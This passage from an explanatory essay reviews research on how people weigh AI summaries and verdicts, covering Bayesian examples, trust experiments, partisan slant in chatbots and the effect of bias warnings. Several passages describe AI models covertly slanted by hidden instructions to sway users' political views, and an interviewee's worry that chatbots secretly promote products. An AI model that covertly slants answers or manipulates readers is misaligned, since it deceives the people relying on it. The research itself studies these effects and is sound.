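Suppose the AI's producer states that its verdicts are right 80% of the time for good and bad cameras alike. The shopper thinks there is a 50% chance that this is true and a 50% chance that the AI praises everything. The shopper therefore expects positive verdicts for (80% + 100%)/2 = 90% of good cameras and (20% + 100%)/2 = 60% of bad ones. These are the same shares as in the first camera example, so the shopper should again be 60% confident that the camera is good after a positive verdict and 20% confident after a negative one.

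The verdict also changes how much the shopper trusts the AI. A positive verdict lowers trust from 1/2 to 1/3, because an honest AI would give one to only half of all cameras, while an AI that praises everything would always give one. A negative verdict raises trust to 1, because an AI that praises everything would never give one. If the first verdict is positive and the shopper looks up another camera, a second positive verdict should raise the shopper's belief that the second camera is good from 50% to only 56%.

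If the shopper instead suspects that the AI's verdicts are random, the right correction is to shrink every shift in belief. A shopper who thinks the AI is equally likely to follow its stated process or flip coins ends up with beliefs of 65% and 35%, the same as halving every shift. General caution therefore suits a reader who suspects random error, while suspected slant calls for a one-sided correction. Noor and Yang show that people who suspect an uninformative process always react less than full trust would justify, and experiments on belief often find this pattern.

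Partial trust can also look like confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Suppose a shopper is 90% sure that a camera is good and thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI's verdicts are coin flips. A negative verdict lowers the shopper's trust in the AI from 50% to about 34%, while a positive one raises it to about 60%. If the AI works as stated, this suspicion will on average push the shopper's belief further in the direction it already leaned.

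In Noor and Yang's theory, a reader can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still suspect the wrong slant or have far too little trust.

### When the reader doesn't know how the AI works

Most readers know neither the stated process nor the true one. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studied this situation with 377 Americans, who judged whether people in 160 photographs were over 21. Participants gave a probability, saw an AI's message that the person was more likely over or under 21, and could then revise their answer. Half of the participants learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time and how often it recognised people in each age group, while the rest learned nothing about it.

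The AI leaned towards "over 21". It gave that message for about 83% of people over 21 and 30% of those under 21. As in the camera example, the message against the slant was more reliable. "Under 21" was right 80% of the time and "over 21" 73%. Participants believed "over 21" was the more reliable message. Those who knew nothing about the AI estimated 58% for "under 21" and 65% for "over 21", and those with the extra information estimated 62% and 71%.

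They may have confused the share of over-21s the AI correctly identified (83%) with the chance that an "over 21" message was right (73%). But this can't be the whole explanation, because participants who never saw those figures ranked the messages in the same order.

The information barely changed how people revised their answers, either. With both groups combined, participants who were slightly inclined to disagree with the AI moved about 8 percentage points towards it after either message. A simple application of Bayes' rule to the AI's true rates would move someone from 45% to 69% after "over 21", and from 55% to 23% after "under 21".

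We can't treat the whole difference as a mistake, because the simple calculation assumes that, within an age group, the faces that mislead participants are no more likely than others to mislead the AI. Kovach and colleagues point out that without some such assumption, an unknown process has no unique Bayesian benchmark. If we allow participants any belief about how the AI handles a particular photograph, Bayes' rule can justify any revision by someone who didn't start at 0% or 100%.

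Accuracy is a clearer sign that participants relied too little on the AI. Their first answers were on the right side of 50% in 61.8% of cases and their final answers in 66.2%, while the AI was right in 76.3%. The AI was more accurate than 91% of participants were in their final answers. Participants who knew nothing about the AI had little reason to defer to it. The others knew that it outperformed most people, but their final answers were no more accurate than the first group's.

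### True and perceived weights

Experimenters can also infer from people's choices how much weight they give an AI, then compare that with the weight the AI's accuracy deserves. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with data from an earlier experiment in which people judged whether news stories were real or fake. The AI was right 75% of the time, and people's first impressions only 51.5%.

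Under Bayes' rule, the strength of a prediction or an impression is the logarithm of its odds of being right. This is log(75/25), or about 1.10, for the AI's prediction and log(51.5/48.5), or about 0.06, for a first impression. An ideal reader who treated the two as independent would therefore give the AI's prediction about 18 times the weight of their own impression. Participants who saw the prediction after forming an impression gave it about half the weight (0.49).

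Because people's impressions were close to guesswork, the figure of 18 is sensitive to small changes in their accuracy. If they had been right 55% of the time, the ideal ratio would be about 5.5, and at 60% it would be about 2.7. But even 2.7 is more than five times the weight that participants gave the AI.

People also differ in ways the average doesn't show. Lu and colleagues estimated that about 46% of participants gave their own impression much more weight than the AI's prediction, while about 20% gave the AI at least as much weight as themselves. The remaining 34% didn't fit clearly into either group. A warning that reduced everyone's trust equally might help some of the 20% on stories the AI gets wrong, but it would worsen the underreliance of the largest group.

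Lu and colleagues simulated groups in which each person had an impression that was right 70% of the time and could see earlier people's judgments. They varied the AI's true accuracy separately from the accuracy people believed it had. When people overtrusted an AI that was right only 55% of the time, the group's eventual verdict was right about 55% of the time, down from 77%. When people undertrusted a strong AI, they only failed to use its information.

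The same asymmetry applies to someone reading alone. A reader who is right 70% of the time loses 15 percentage points of accuracy by following an AI that is right 55% of the time, and misses a 15-point gain by ignoring one that is right 85% of the time. Both mistakes fall equally short of the best choice, but only the first makes the reader less accurate than they would be without an AI.

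## How readers' own views distort their trust

Anyone can notice whether an AI's summary agrees with what they already think, even though few readers can look up how accurate its summaries are. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2023) model what happens over a long period when people judge sources by whether they agree with them. The model covers information sources in general, with examples such as news reports about face masks and election fraud, and applies to AI summaries only insofar as readers judge them the same way.

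### Trust based on agreement

Suppose a shopper researches many cameras. For each one, the shopper forms an impression from the photos and specifications, then reads an AI summary of the reviews. The cameras vary in quality and in how famous their brands are, and we assume the two are unrelated. Fame may still sway both the shopper and the AI.

The model describes the shopper and the AI with correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two things rise and fall together. Accuracy is the correlation between each one's assessments and the cameras' true quality, so an accuracy of 0.7 doesn't mean being right 70% of the time. Bias is the correlation between those assessments and the brands' fame.

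The shopper never finds out the true quality, but can observe how closely the summaries agree with their own impressions. If the shopper's errors and the AI's are otherwise unrelated, this agreement, which is also a correlation, is:

agreement = (reader accuracy × source accuracy) + (reader bias × source bias)

The accuracies matter because both parties respond to quality, and the biases because both respond to fame. But the shopper believes that their own impressions are unbiased, and so interprets all of the agreement as a sign of accuracy:

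agreement = reader accuracy × trust

Trust here is the accuracy that the shopper believes the AI has. Combining the two equations and dividing by reader accuracy gives the shopper's trust in the long run:

trust = source accuracy + (reader bias × source bias) / reader accuracy

The table shows the results for a shopper with an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1 towards famous brands.

| AI | Accuracy | Bias | Agreement with shopper | Shopper's trust | Bias the shopper perceives |
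|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.7 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.70 | −0.40 |
| Like-minded | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Opposed | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.72 |

The shopper trusts the neutral AI exactly as much as its accuracy warrants, but trusts the like-minded AI even more and therefore chooses it. If camera quality has a variance of 1, relying on the like-minded AI leaves an average squared error of 0.81, compared with 0.51 for the neutral one. The opposed AI is as accurate as the like-minded one, but the shopper trusts it only a third as much.

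A second shopper, biased against famous brands, would trust the AI that shares the first shopper's bias at only 0.25. The right level for both shoppers is 0.5. The same summaries can therefore lead one reader to rely on the AI too much and another too little.

### How a small bias grows

The shopper's bias has such a large effect because their own judgment is poor. Someone with an accuracy of 0.2 can expect an agreement of only 0.2 with a perfect AI. Measured against that 0.2, the extra 0.05 of agreement that comes from a shared liking for famous brands looks like an extra 0.25 of accuracy. If the shopper's accuracy were 0.8, the same 0.05 would add only about 0.06 to the AI's apparent accuracy. Trust in the like-minded AI would then be about 0.56, and the shopper would choose the neutral AI despite being just as biased.

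People who know little about a subject have the most to gain from a good summary, but in this model their trust is also the easiest to distort. The less accurate shopper would place a trust of 0.5 in an AI that judged cameras only by how famous their brands were, with an accuracy of 0 and a bias of 1. Trust can also be negative. If an AI had an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of −0.6, the same shopper's trust in it would be −0.1, and the shopper would treat its praise as a sign of a bad camera.

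In the last column of the table, the shopper also knows how famous each brand is. The shopper's impressions favour famous brands, but the shopper considers them unbiased and so concludes that famous brands really are better. As a result, the neutral AI appears biased against famous brands, while the like-minded AI appears almost neutral. When a reader complains that an AI is biased, the complaint may therefore be due more to the reader's own bias than to the AI's.

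Readers who are unsure of their own accuracy can also become overconfident. Suppose the shopper uses an AI with an accuracy of 0.89 and a bias of 0.45. Its agreement with the shopper's impressions is about 0.22. Unbiased impressions with an accuracy of 0.2 couldn't agree that closely with any AI, so the shopper concludes that their own judgment is better than they thought. In Gentzkow and colleagues' example, the shopper comes to trust this biased AI completely, but would give a perfectly accurate one a trust of only 0.89.

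### Readers who think they are unbiased

These results depend on readers being certain that their own reasoning is unbiased. Gentzkow and colleagues defend this assumption with psychological research showing that people's views bias their judgment and that people overlook or underestimate this. They also argue that readers need a standard to measure sources against, because without one they could never tell whether a source was accurate, useless or systematically wrong. The standard could be something other than the reader's own reasoning, such as a parent, the Bible or a news outlet the reader trusts unusually strongly.

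In an extension, readers believe they have a small bias, and the main results still hold if the bias they assume is small enough. But these readers are still certain how biased they are, so the extension doesn't cover people who are unsure.

Admitting to a bias doesn't automatically correct it, either. Suppose the shopper in the table realises they have a bias of 0.1 but doesn't know which brands are famous. An agreement of 0.15 could come from a neutral AI with an accuracy of 0.75 or from one that shares the shopper's bias and has an accuracy of 0.5. The shopper should be less sure of the AI, but can't tell which of the two it is. Learning which brands are famous would help, because the shopper could then check whether the AI favours them.

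Another assumption of the model is that readers never learn the truth. This is more realistic for a voter reading about election fraud than for a shopper, who can buy the camera and find out how good it is.

Another assumption is that shoppers' errors are unrelated to the AI's except through bias. This assumption fails when shoppers have already read some of the reviews. If a shopper and the AI rely on the same unrepresentative reviews, this will also make them agree, and the shopper will trust the AI too much even if neither is biased.

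### Reading more than one source

It seems natural to recommend that people read sources with different slants. In the model, this sometimes reduces disagreement and sometimes creates it.

Suppose half of shoppers have a bias of 0.1 towards famous brands and half have an equal bias against them. There are three AIs, and none makes random errors. One is perfectly accurate, and the other two have equal and opposite biases. We can measure the disagreement between the two groups of shoppers on a scale from 0 to 1.

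If the slanted AIs have biases of 0.6 and −0.6, shoppers who use only one AI choose the one biased toward their own view, and they disagree by about 0.35. Reading all three reduces the disagreement to 0.2. But if the biases are 0.9 and −0.9, the slanted AIs are too extreme to appeal to either group. Shoppers who use only one AI then all choose the accurate one and agree completely, while those who read all three still disagree by 0.2.

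People who read everything disagree just as much in both cases because they give more weight to whatever the AIs say that fits their own impressions. With three AIs to combine, they can produce the slant that suits them best.

Gentzkow and colleagues also consider news outlets that choose their own slant and earn more from people who trust them more. An outlet with no competitors and equal numbers of customers on both sides chooses to be accurate and neutral. When entering the market is cheap enough, other outlets adopt the slants that each side trusts most. Producers of AI summaries could also be tempted to slant them if readers switched to whichever system they found most agreeable.

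### Strong first opinions

The model describes trust that builds up over time. Experiments usually examine the simpler question of how far one piece of advice moves people who already have an opinion. In the experiment on judging ages from photographs, Kovach and colleagues collected 60,252 pairs of judgments from before and after an AI's message. The table shows the average change among participants who were nearly certain at first.

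| First opinion | AI's message | Average belief that the person is over 21 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% sure the person is over 21 | "Over 21" | Changes by less than 1 percentage point |
| At least 90% sure the person is over 21 | "Under 21" | Falls from 97.6% to 77.6% |
| At most 10% sure the person is over 21 | "Over 21" | Rises from 2.5% to 31.8% |

Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a strong opinion, and much less when it contradicted a mild one. Applying Bayes' rule in the simple way described earlier gives the opposite pattern. Someone who starts at 2.5% should rise only to about 7% after the AI says "over 21", and someone who starts at 97.6% should fall only to about 91% after it says "under 21".

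By that standard, participants relied too much on the AI when they were nearly certain and too little when they were unsure. But their first answers were often wrong, so their stated certainty may have been exaggerated. If so, lowering it from 98% was often wise. These results are also averages of very different reactions. Participants left their answer unchanged in 78.6% of cases, and 32 of the 377 never changed an answer.

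When the AI agreed with participants, their confidence barely changed, even if they weren't already certain. After an "over 21" message, the average change was close to zero among participants who were already more than about 62% sure. Under the simple version of Bayes' rule, someone who was 75% sure should have become about 89% sure. Even if the AI and the participant partly relied on the same features of the face, their agreement should have made participants somewhat more confident.

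Kovach and colleagues explain this with a rule called weighted inertial updating. Under this rule, people treat the message "more likely over 21" as requiring a belief of at least 50%. If their belief already meets that, they leave it alone. Otherwise they move part of the way to 50%, and the best fit to the data was 56% of the way. This rule predicted the average answers better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule. If people read summaries in the same way, a favourable one will bring sceptics closer to neutral and have no effect on fans.

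Information about the AI's accuracy barely changed how participants revised their answers. It also hardly affected their final estimates of the AI's overall accuracy, which averaged 68% among participants who had seen the true figure of 76% and 67% among the others. So either the first group didn't fully believe the figure or they didn't remember it.

Guessing a stranger's age involves no loyalty or identity, and the AI in that task gave its verdict without reasons. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, used written answers instead and found that people with stronger initial opinions changed their views less. Their 304 participants each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions taken from an online debating forum, before and after reading an AI's response. On a 100-point scale, participants moved towards the AI an average of 15.4 points for factual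 claims and 10.9 points for opinions.

The two experiments differ in too many ways for us to tell why strong opinions had opposite effects. Perhaps people who are sure about a fact or a political question usually have reasons, whereas people who are sure about a face have only an impression. If so, Wu and colleagues' results are a better guide to how people read summaries.

### Misreading the AI

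In 19.3% of the judgments that Wu and colleagues collected, participants moved away from the AI's position. Some of them had misunderstood that position, so moving away from it didn't necessarily mean they distrusted the AI. After each response, participants also stated whether the AI considered the claim true or false, or whether it agreed with the opinion, and they got this wrong 9.8% of the time.

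The share of participants who moved away from the AI's position fell to 12.2% when the researchers measured movement from the position participants thought the AI had taken. Misreading therefore accounts for a little over a third of the apparent rejections. Participants moved away from the AI's actual position in 75% of the cases they had misread, compared with 13% of the other cases.

The task probably caused some of the misreading. For factual claims, the AI answered a related question, such as where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, and participants had to work out what the answer implied about the claim. Readers of summaries often have to make similar inferences. For example, a shopper who wants to photograph birds may read only that a camera has a slow burst mode, and has to know whether that matters.

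Participants who were less sure of their first opinion misread the AI more often. This may simply be because they paid less attention to subjects they knew little about. The analysis doesn't cover whether they tended to mistake the AI's disagreement for support, which would be a clearer sign of reader bias.

Some of the remaining 12.2% may reflect imprecision rather than deliberate rejection, since participants answered with a slider and large movements away from the AI were rare. But distrust probably played a part, because participants moved away from the AI's actual position in about 23% of cases when it used phrases such as "I'm not sure", compared with about 18% when it sounded neutral or confident. All of the AI's factual answers were correct, so any movement away from it on those questions was a mistake.

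A reader who misreads a summary and then follows what they think it says may trust it completely. An experimenter who recorded only which way the reader's view moved would still count the misreading as underreliance. Telling the reader how accurate the AI is would make the error worse.

### Political views

In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi tested whether people's errors favor their political views. At Luiss University in Rome, 76 participants stated their views on foreign policy, immigration, the economy and LGBT rights, then judged whether 30 short news items were true or false. People wrote the first ten items. An AI wrote the false items among the next ten, though participants didn't know this. The last ten came with another AI's estimate of the probability that each item was true.

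Participants were more likely to accept false news that supported their views and to reject true news that contradicted them. In the first ten items, participants with an extreme view on the issue that favoured the wrong answer were 6.3 percentage points more likely to make an error than those with no leaning. Gentzkow and colleagues start from this kind of reader bias, which appeared here without any AI involvement.

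Even with the AI's estimates, the gap grew from 6.3 to about 15 percentage points in the last ten items. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 82% for the first ten items to 80% for the last ten. Participants rejected more true items than in the second set, though that difference could be due to chance. Manghi suggests that seeing an AI verdict made people more suspicious in general, and that they directed their suspicion at news they didn't like.

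The experiment can't establish that the AI's estimates caused the change, because everyone saw the three sets in the same order and each set used different news items. LGBT rights accounted for 36% of the items participants saw in the last set but 7% in the second, so the last set may have provoked stronger feelings. The larger gap remained after adjustments for topic and for the order of items within each set, but the items may have differed in other ways.

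The clearest problem with the AI's estimates was vagueness, which had little to do with politics. Participants' error rate was 26 percentage points higher when the AI gave a probability between 35% and 65% than when it gave a more definite answer, or 16 points higher after adjustment for item type. Those items may simply have been harder for both people and the AI. Participants showed no sign of ignoring vague estimates more often when the estimates contradicted their politics.

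### Forgetting what is missing

A reader's first opinion can also affect which evidence they see. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) studied how people handle a source that mostly shows them evidence for what they already think.

A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

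In one round, the first number was 150, so most participants guessed "above 100". The computer then showed them 110, 150 and 110, and hid 50 and 90. The average of the four visible numbers is 130. But a participant who remembers the rule knows that both hidden numbers are below 100, so they should count each as 70, the average of 50, 70 and 90. The best estimate is then (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110.

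Participants' average estimate in this round was 119, about halfway between the right answer and the answer they would get by ignoring the hidden numbers. A comparison group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one and estimated 110 on average, so they could evidently do the arithmetic when all the evidence was on the screen.

The halfway result reflects a mix of participants, many of whom corrected almost perfectly for the hidden numbers and many of whom ignored them completely. Enke concludes that people often didn't think of the hidden numbers at all. When the visible numbers were harder to average, more people forgot about the hidden ones, even though these were just as easy to infer. An on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers reduced the neglect by about half. Practising on six earlier tasks with feedback made no difference.

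Other experiments have found similar neglect. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin let some participants decide whether to reveal a number to others. They tended to reveal favourable numbers and withhold unfavourable ones, but many recipients weren't suspicious enough when they received nothing, though repeated feedback did help in this experiment.

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of the same error among investors who could learn from other people's results. The error was worse when those people were more sophisticated, presumably because skilled investors avoid more of the bad projects, leaving fewer bad results to observe.

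Readers of AI summaries have a harder task than Enke's participants, who knew how many numbers were missing and why. If a summary mentions four satisfied buyers, a shopper doesn't know how many other buyers there were or how the AI chose these four. A shopper who forgets about omissions will treat the four as typical and rely too much on the summary, even without any particular faith in the AI.

### Questions that suggest their own answer

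In Enke's experiment, the computer selected the evidence based on the participant's first guess. People who ask an AI for a summary can cause a similar selection by how they word their question.

Suppose 40 reviews of a camera mention its battery, 25 with praise and 15 with complaints. A shopper who asks what buyers think of the battery should learn that opinions are mixed but mostly favourable. One who asks why the battery is so bad may get a summary of only the 15 complaints, and one who asks what people love about it may get only the praise. Each summary could accurately describe the reviews it covers and still be slanted, because the shopper's question led the AI to leave out the rest.

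*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies on subjects such as caffeine, nuclear energy and crime. People's existing beliefs influenced their search terms, and the results reflected those terms, so people changed their minds less. The effect occurred with ChatGPT as well as with Google.

Leading questions can also increase trust in the AI. In the model of Gentzkow and colleagues, a slanted AI gains trust from readers on one side and loses it on the other. But if everyone asks leading questions, the AI's answers lean towards each reader's own view. Suppose these answers have an accuracy of 0.5 and a bias of 0.5 in the same direction as the reader's bias. The shopper who favours famous brands and the one who dislikes them will then both trust the AI at 0.75, even if it would have given a neutral answer to a neutral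 question.

The shopper's random mistakes can also affect how they word the question. Someone who misreads the specifications and asks why the battery is so weak may receive a list of complaints that seems to confirm the mistake. This makes the AI agree with the shopper more often without making it more accurate, so trust could rise even above 0.75. Asking the same question again, or asking a second AI, may produce the same false confirmation.

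## What readers believe about the AI's bias, and what those beliefs do

Some readers consider an AI neutral, while others think it favours their political opponents. Believing that an AI is biased can make readers discount what it writes, whether or not the bias exists. Most of the research concerns chatbots that answer political questions, so it is unclear which findings also apply to summaries.

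### Chatbots compared with the news

Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Action, Ease & Personalization*, interviewed regular users of AI chatbots in the United States and India for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation. Many interviewees thought that most news sources had a political slant, but they disagreed about chatbots. According to CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, some worried about bias, including one who suspected that chatbots might secretly promote products, while others saw them as less biased than other sources. One American said chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so can't give biased information, and an Indian interviewee called them "nothing but a library".

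Several Americans told CNTI they thought chatbots were unbiased because they draw on multiple sources. But an AI that draws on many sources can still favour some of them, as shown by the different newspapers ChatGPT and Google chose. Only one interviewee asked how much of an answer came from each source. Most took links as proof of accuracy and rarely opened them.

These interviews can't show how common each view is, and they left out people who avoid chatbots. Surveys of the general public are less favourable. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), only 20% of people said they trusted news from AI chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. Trust in news from chatbots was higher among people who use them (44%) than among those who don't (17%).

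Someone may consider a chatbot impartial but expect it to get facts wrong, so trust and perceived neutrality are different. Still, trust in chatbots seems less partisan than trust in the news. The American Press Institute found that 22% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans had confidence in national news, while confidence in chatbots was low in both parties and did not differ significantly between them.

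### Perceived and measured slant

People who don't think much about an AI's politics may still notice a slant when asked to look for one. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of the answers. On 18 of the 30 questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

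In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 controversial issues without telling them which model had written each answer. On average, people on the liberal side of an issue approved of the default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama more than people on the conservative side did. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the exception.

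Participants also rated how biased and how fair each answer was, and these ratings correlated closely with their approval of it. A reader who calls an answer biased may therefore mean little more than that they dislike it. Dislike can't explain all of Westwood and colleagues' results, though, because Democrats also noticed a slant towards their own side.

Researchers can also measure slant without asking readers. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 41 models' answers to a political survey with those of 60,000 Americans and placed every model on the Democratic side of the scale. The Washington Post counted how often six models gave arguments for only one side. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that most leaned left and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both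 sides in 93% of cases. This broadly matches perceptions in the earlier study, where people saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's.

The two kinds of measurement don't always agree. Participants in Westwood and colleagues' study saw the Chinese company DeepSeek's models as close to neutral on average, but the Post found DeepSeek's model among the most left-leaning. The studies used different versions of the models, so the slant may have changed. If it did, a reader's opinion of DeepSeek could have been accurate in 2025 but outdated a year later.

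Measured slant also depends on the test. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of the answers the Post tested. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test and got similar results. But the Post had limited answers to 30 words. Without that limit, the share fell to 62%, and without any of the Post's instructions about style and length, it fell to 34%. Very short answers leave little room for a second side, which may be a problem for short summaries too.

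With summaries, perceived and actual bias can differ simply because most readers haven't seen the source. A faithful summary of an angry, partisan article may seem slanted, while one that softens the anger, as the AI-powered browsers tended to do, may seem fair. Readers' own views also affect how biased a summary seems, as with the shopper who liked famous brands and so thought a neutral AI was biased against those brands.

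Hall similarly points out that people may see a factually correct answer as slanted and an incorrect one as neutral. A company can therefore use surveys of perceived slant to learn whether people will regard its AI as fair, but not whether its summaries are faithful.

### Telling people that ChatGPT leans against their party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when people learn of an AI's possible slant just before they use it. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves.

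Participants rated how strongly they agreed with one of these beliefs on a scale from 0 to 4. They then exchanged three messages each with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1). The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as possible without inventing evidence. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement again.

Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group saw a blank screen. A second read a general caution that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. A third read that ChatGPT's training data contained a lot of material from the other side of politics (liberal for Republicans, right-wing for Democrats), so its answers might lean that way.

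The fourth group read the same warning along with facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to Democrats. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each participant also saw a photograph of Altman with a politician from the other party.

| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief | Reduction in persuasion |
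|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 points | – |
| General caution about bias | No detectable difference from no message | – |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | 0.93 points | 23% (95% interval: 9 to 35%) |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 points | 28% (95% interval: 16 to 40%) |

The strongest message also reduced the share of participants who completely gave up the mistaken belief, from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general caution about bias had almost no effect, but participants reacted when they learned that the bias was against their own side.

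The effect appeared among both Democrats and Republicans. It was somewhat larger among Democrats, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against them. The warnings made members of both parties more likely to think this and largely closed the gap.

In the transcripts, participants who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued more, and showed little sign of being more dismissive. They seem to have used the extra effort to defend what they already believed. DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected that participants might instead save effort by ignoring a source they distrusted.

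### What the discounting cost

ChatGPT's arguments supported the expert consensus, so the participants who discounted them learned less. If the arguments had supported a falsehood, discounting them would have protected participants. The experiment therefore shows that perceived bias reduces an AI's influence, but not that it helps people tell good arguments from bad ones.

The warnings about ChatGPT's slant reduced persuasion whether or not a participant's mistaken belief matched their party's position. This suggests that participants became more resistant in general instead of asking which arguments the slant would affect, as an ideal reader would. For example, if a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left, and ChatGPT then argues against rent control, its case should be more convincing because it goes against the supposed bias. However, the comparison between matching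 and non-matching beliefs involves smaller groups, and some participants may not have known which party usually supports a policy.

The warnings left most of ChatGPT's influence intact. Even after the strongest one, participants moved 0.86 points towards the economists' view, or about 72% as far as those who saw no message.

These percentages may not apply to summaries. ChatGPT was trying to persuade participants, had information about their beliefs and could reply to their objections. A summary has none of these advantages, so a suspicious reader could reject it more easily. But readers may also not notice that there is anything to resist. CNTI's interviewees generally assumed that a chatbot's text reflected its linked sources accurately, and someone who assumes this may attribute a claim to a trusted newspaper even if they distrust the AI. A reader's opinion of the AI can probably still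 change how they respond to the same text, but the size of the effect may be quite different.

### Using a biased model without a warning

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, examined the opposite situation, in which the AI really was biased and nobody told the participants. They randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, and used hidden instructions to create the slant.

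In one task, participants used the model to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than an ordinary marriage. They gave their opinions before and after the conversation. In the other task, they played a mayor who had to divide money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then submitted a final version.

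Participants generally moved towards the model's side, even when it opposed their own. The table shows how the budgets changed in the two groups whose model opposed their party.

| Area | Democrats using the conservative model | Republicans using the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 percentage points | +5.0 percentage points |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
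| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All of these changes except the last were statistically significant. The results for opinions were similar but less uniform. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model made participants of both parties less favourable than the neutral model did. The liberal model made no additional difference, because the neutral one had already moved people in a liberal direction.

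Afterwards, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the model they had used was biased. Among those with a biased model, 54% said that it was or probably was. The model did not influence these participants significantly more or less than those who hadn't noticed the bias. People who said they knew more about AI than average were somewhat less affected in a few of the comparisons, but the researchers consider this only a lead for future studies.

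The 54% may overstate how well people could spot the bias, because some participants might call any AI biased. We would need to compare the 54% with the share who called the neutral model biased.

### Whether the two results conflict

In one experiment, people who believed the AI was biased moved less towards its view. In the other, recognising the bias seemed to make no difference. But the experiments made different comparisons, and their results are compatible.

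DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly assigned who saw a warning, so the warning must have caused the difference between the groups. Fisher and colleagues couldn't randomly assign who noticed the bias, and participants who read carefully may have been more likely both to notice the slant and to absorb the model's arguments. If so, noticing could have protected them somewhat without producing a visible difference between those who noticed and those who didn't. Participants also answered the question about bias only after the conversation, when those the model had persuaded may have been more inclined to consider it fair.

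The second experiment was also small, with about 100 participants who noticed the bias and about 85 who didn't. If people's answers varied as much as in the first experiment, a comparison between groups of this size would detect an effect as large as the strongest warning's only about 40% of the time. Fisher and colleagues analysed Democrats and Republicans separately, which lowers the chance further, and they acknowledge that the sample may have been too small. Their result is therefore better evidence against strong protection than against a 28% reduction.

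The experiments also differed in what information participants had about the bias. The warnings that worked stated the direction of the bias and its supposed cause, and participants read them before seeing any arguments. In the other experiment, participants had to discover the slant while using the model, and they were asked only whether it was biased, not in which direction. Those with only a vague sense of bias were in a similar position to people who read the general caution, which also had no detectable effect.

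Participants' existing beliefs may also matter. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose people who held a definite belief, so they had something to defend. Few people have firm opinions about covenant marriage, and someone without an opinion can recognise a slant but have no view of their own to replace it with. Readers often turn to a summary because they don't know the subject, so they are more like Fisher and colleagues' participants.

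A third experiment gave people clues about the AI's leaning but no warning. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans checked political headlines with chatbots that used either left-leaning or right-leaning sources. Before using a chatbot, participants saw examples of its sources, such as The Guardian or Fox News, and coloured badges in its answers marked each source's leaning.

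Participants came to trust true headlines more and false ones less, even when the chatbot leaned against their own politics. The chatbot's perceived leaning mattered only for true headlines that were far from the participant's politics. Trust in those headlines rose less when a politically distant chatbot confirmed them. Here too, discounting the chatbot made people less receptive to accurate information. Chatbots that were wrong or gave no clear verdict also influenced people.

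Together, the three experiments suggest that people can know or suspect that an AI leans against them and still largely follow it. An explicit warning about the direction of the bias weakens its influence but doesn't remove it.

### Learning how accurate an AI is

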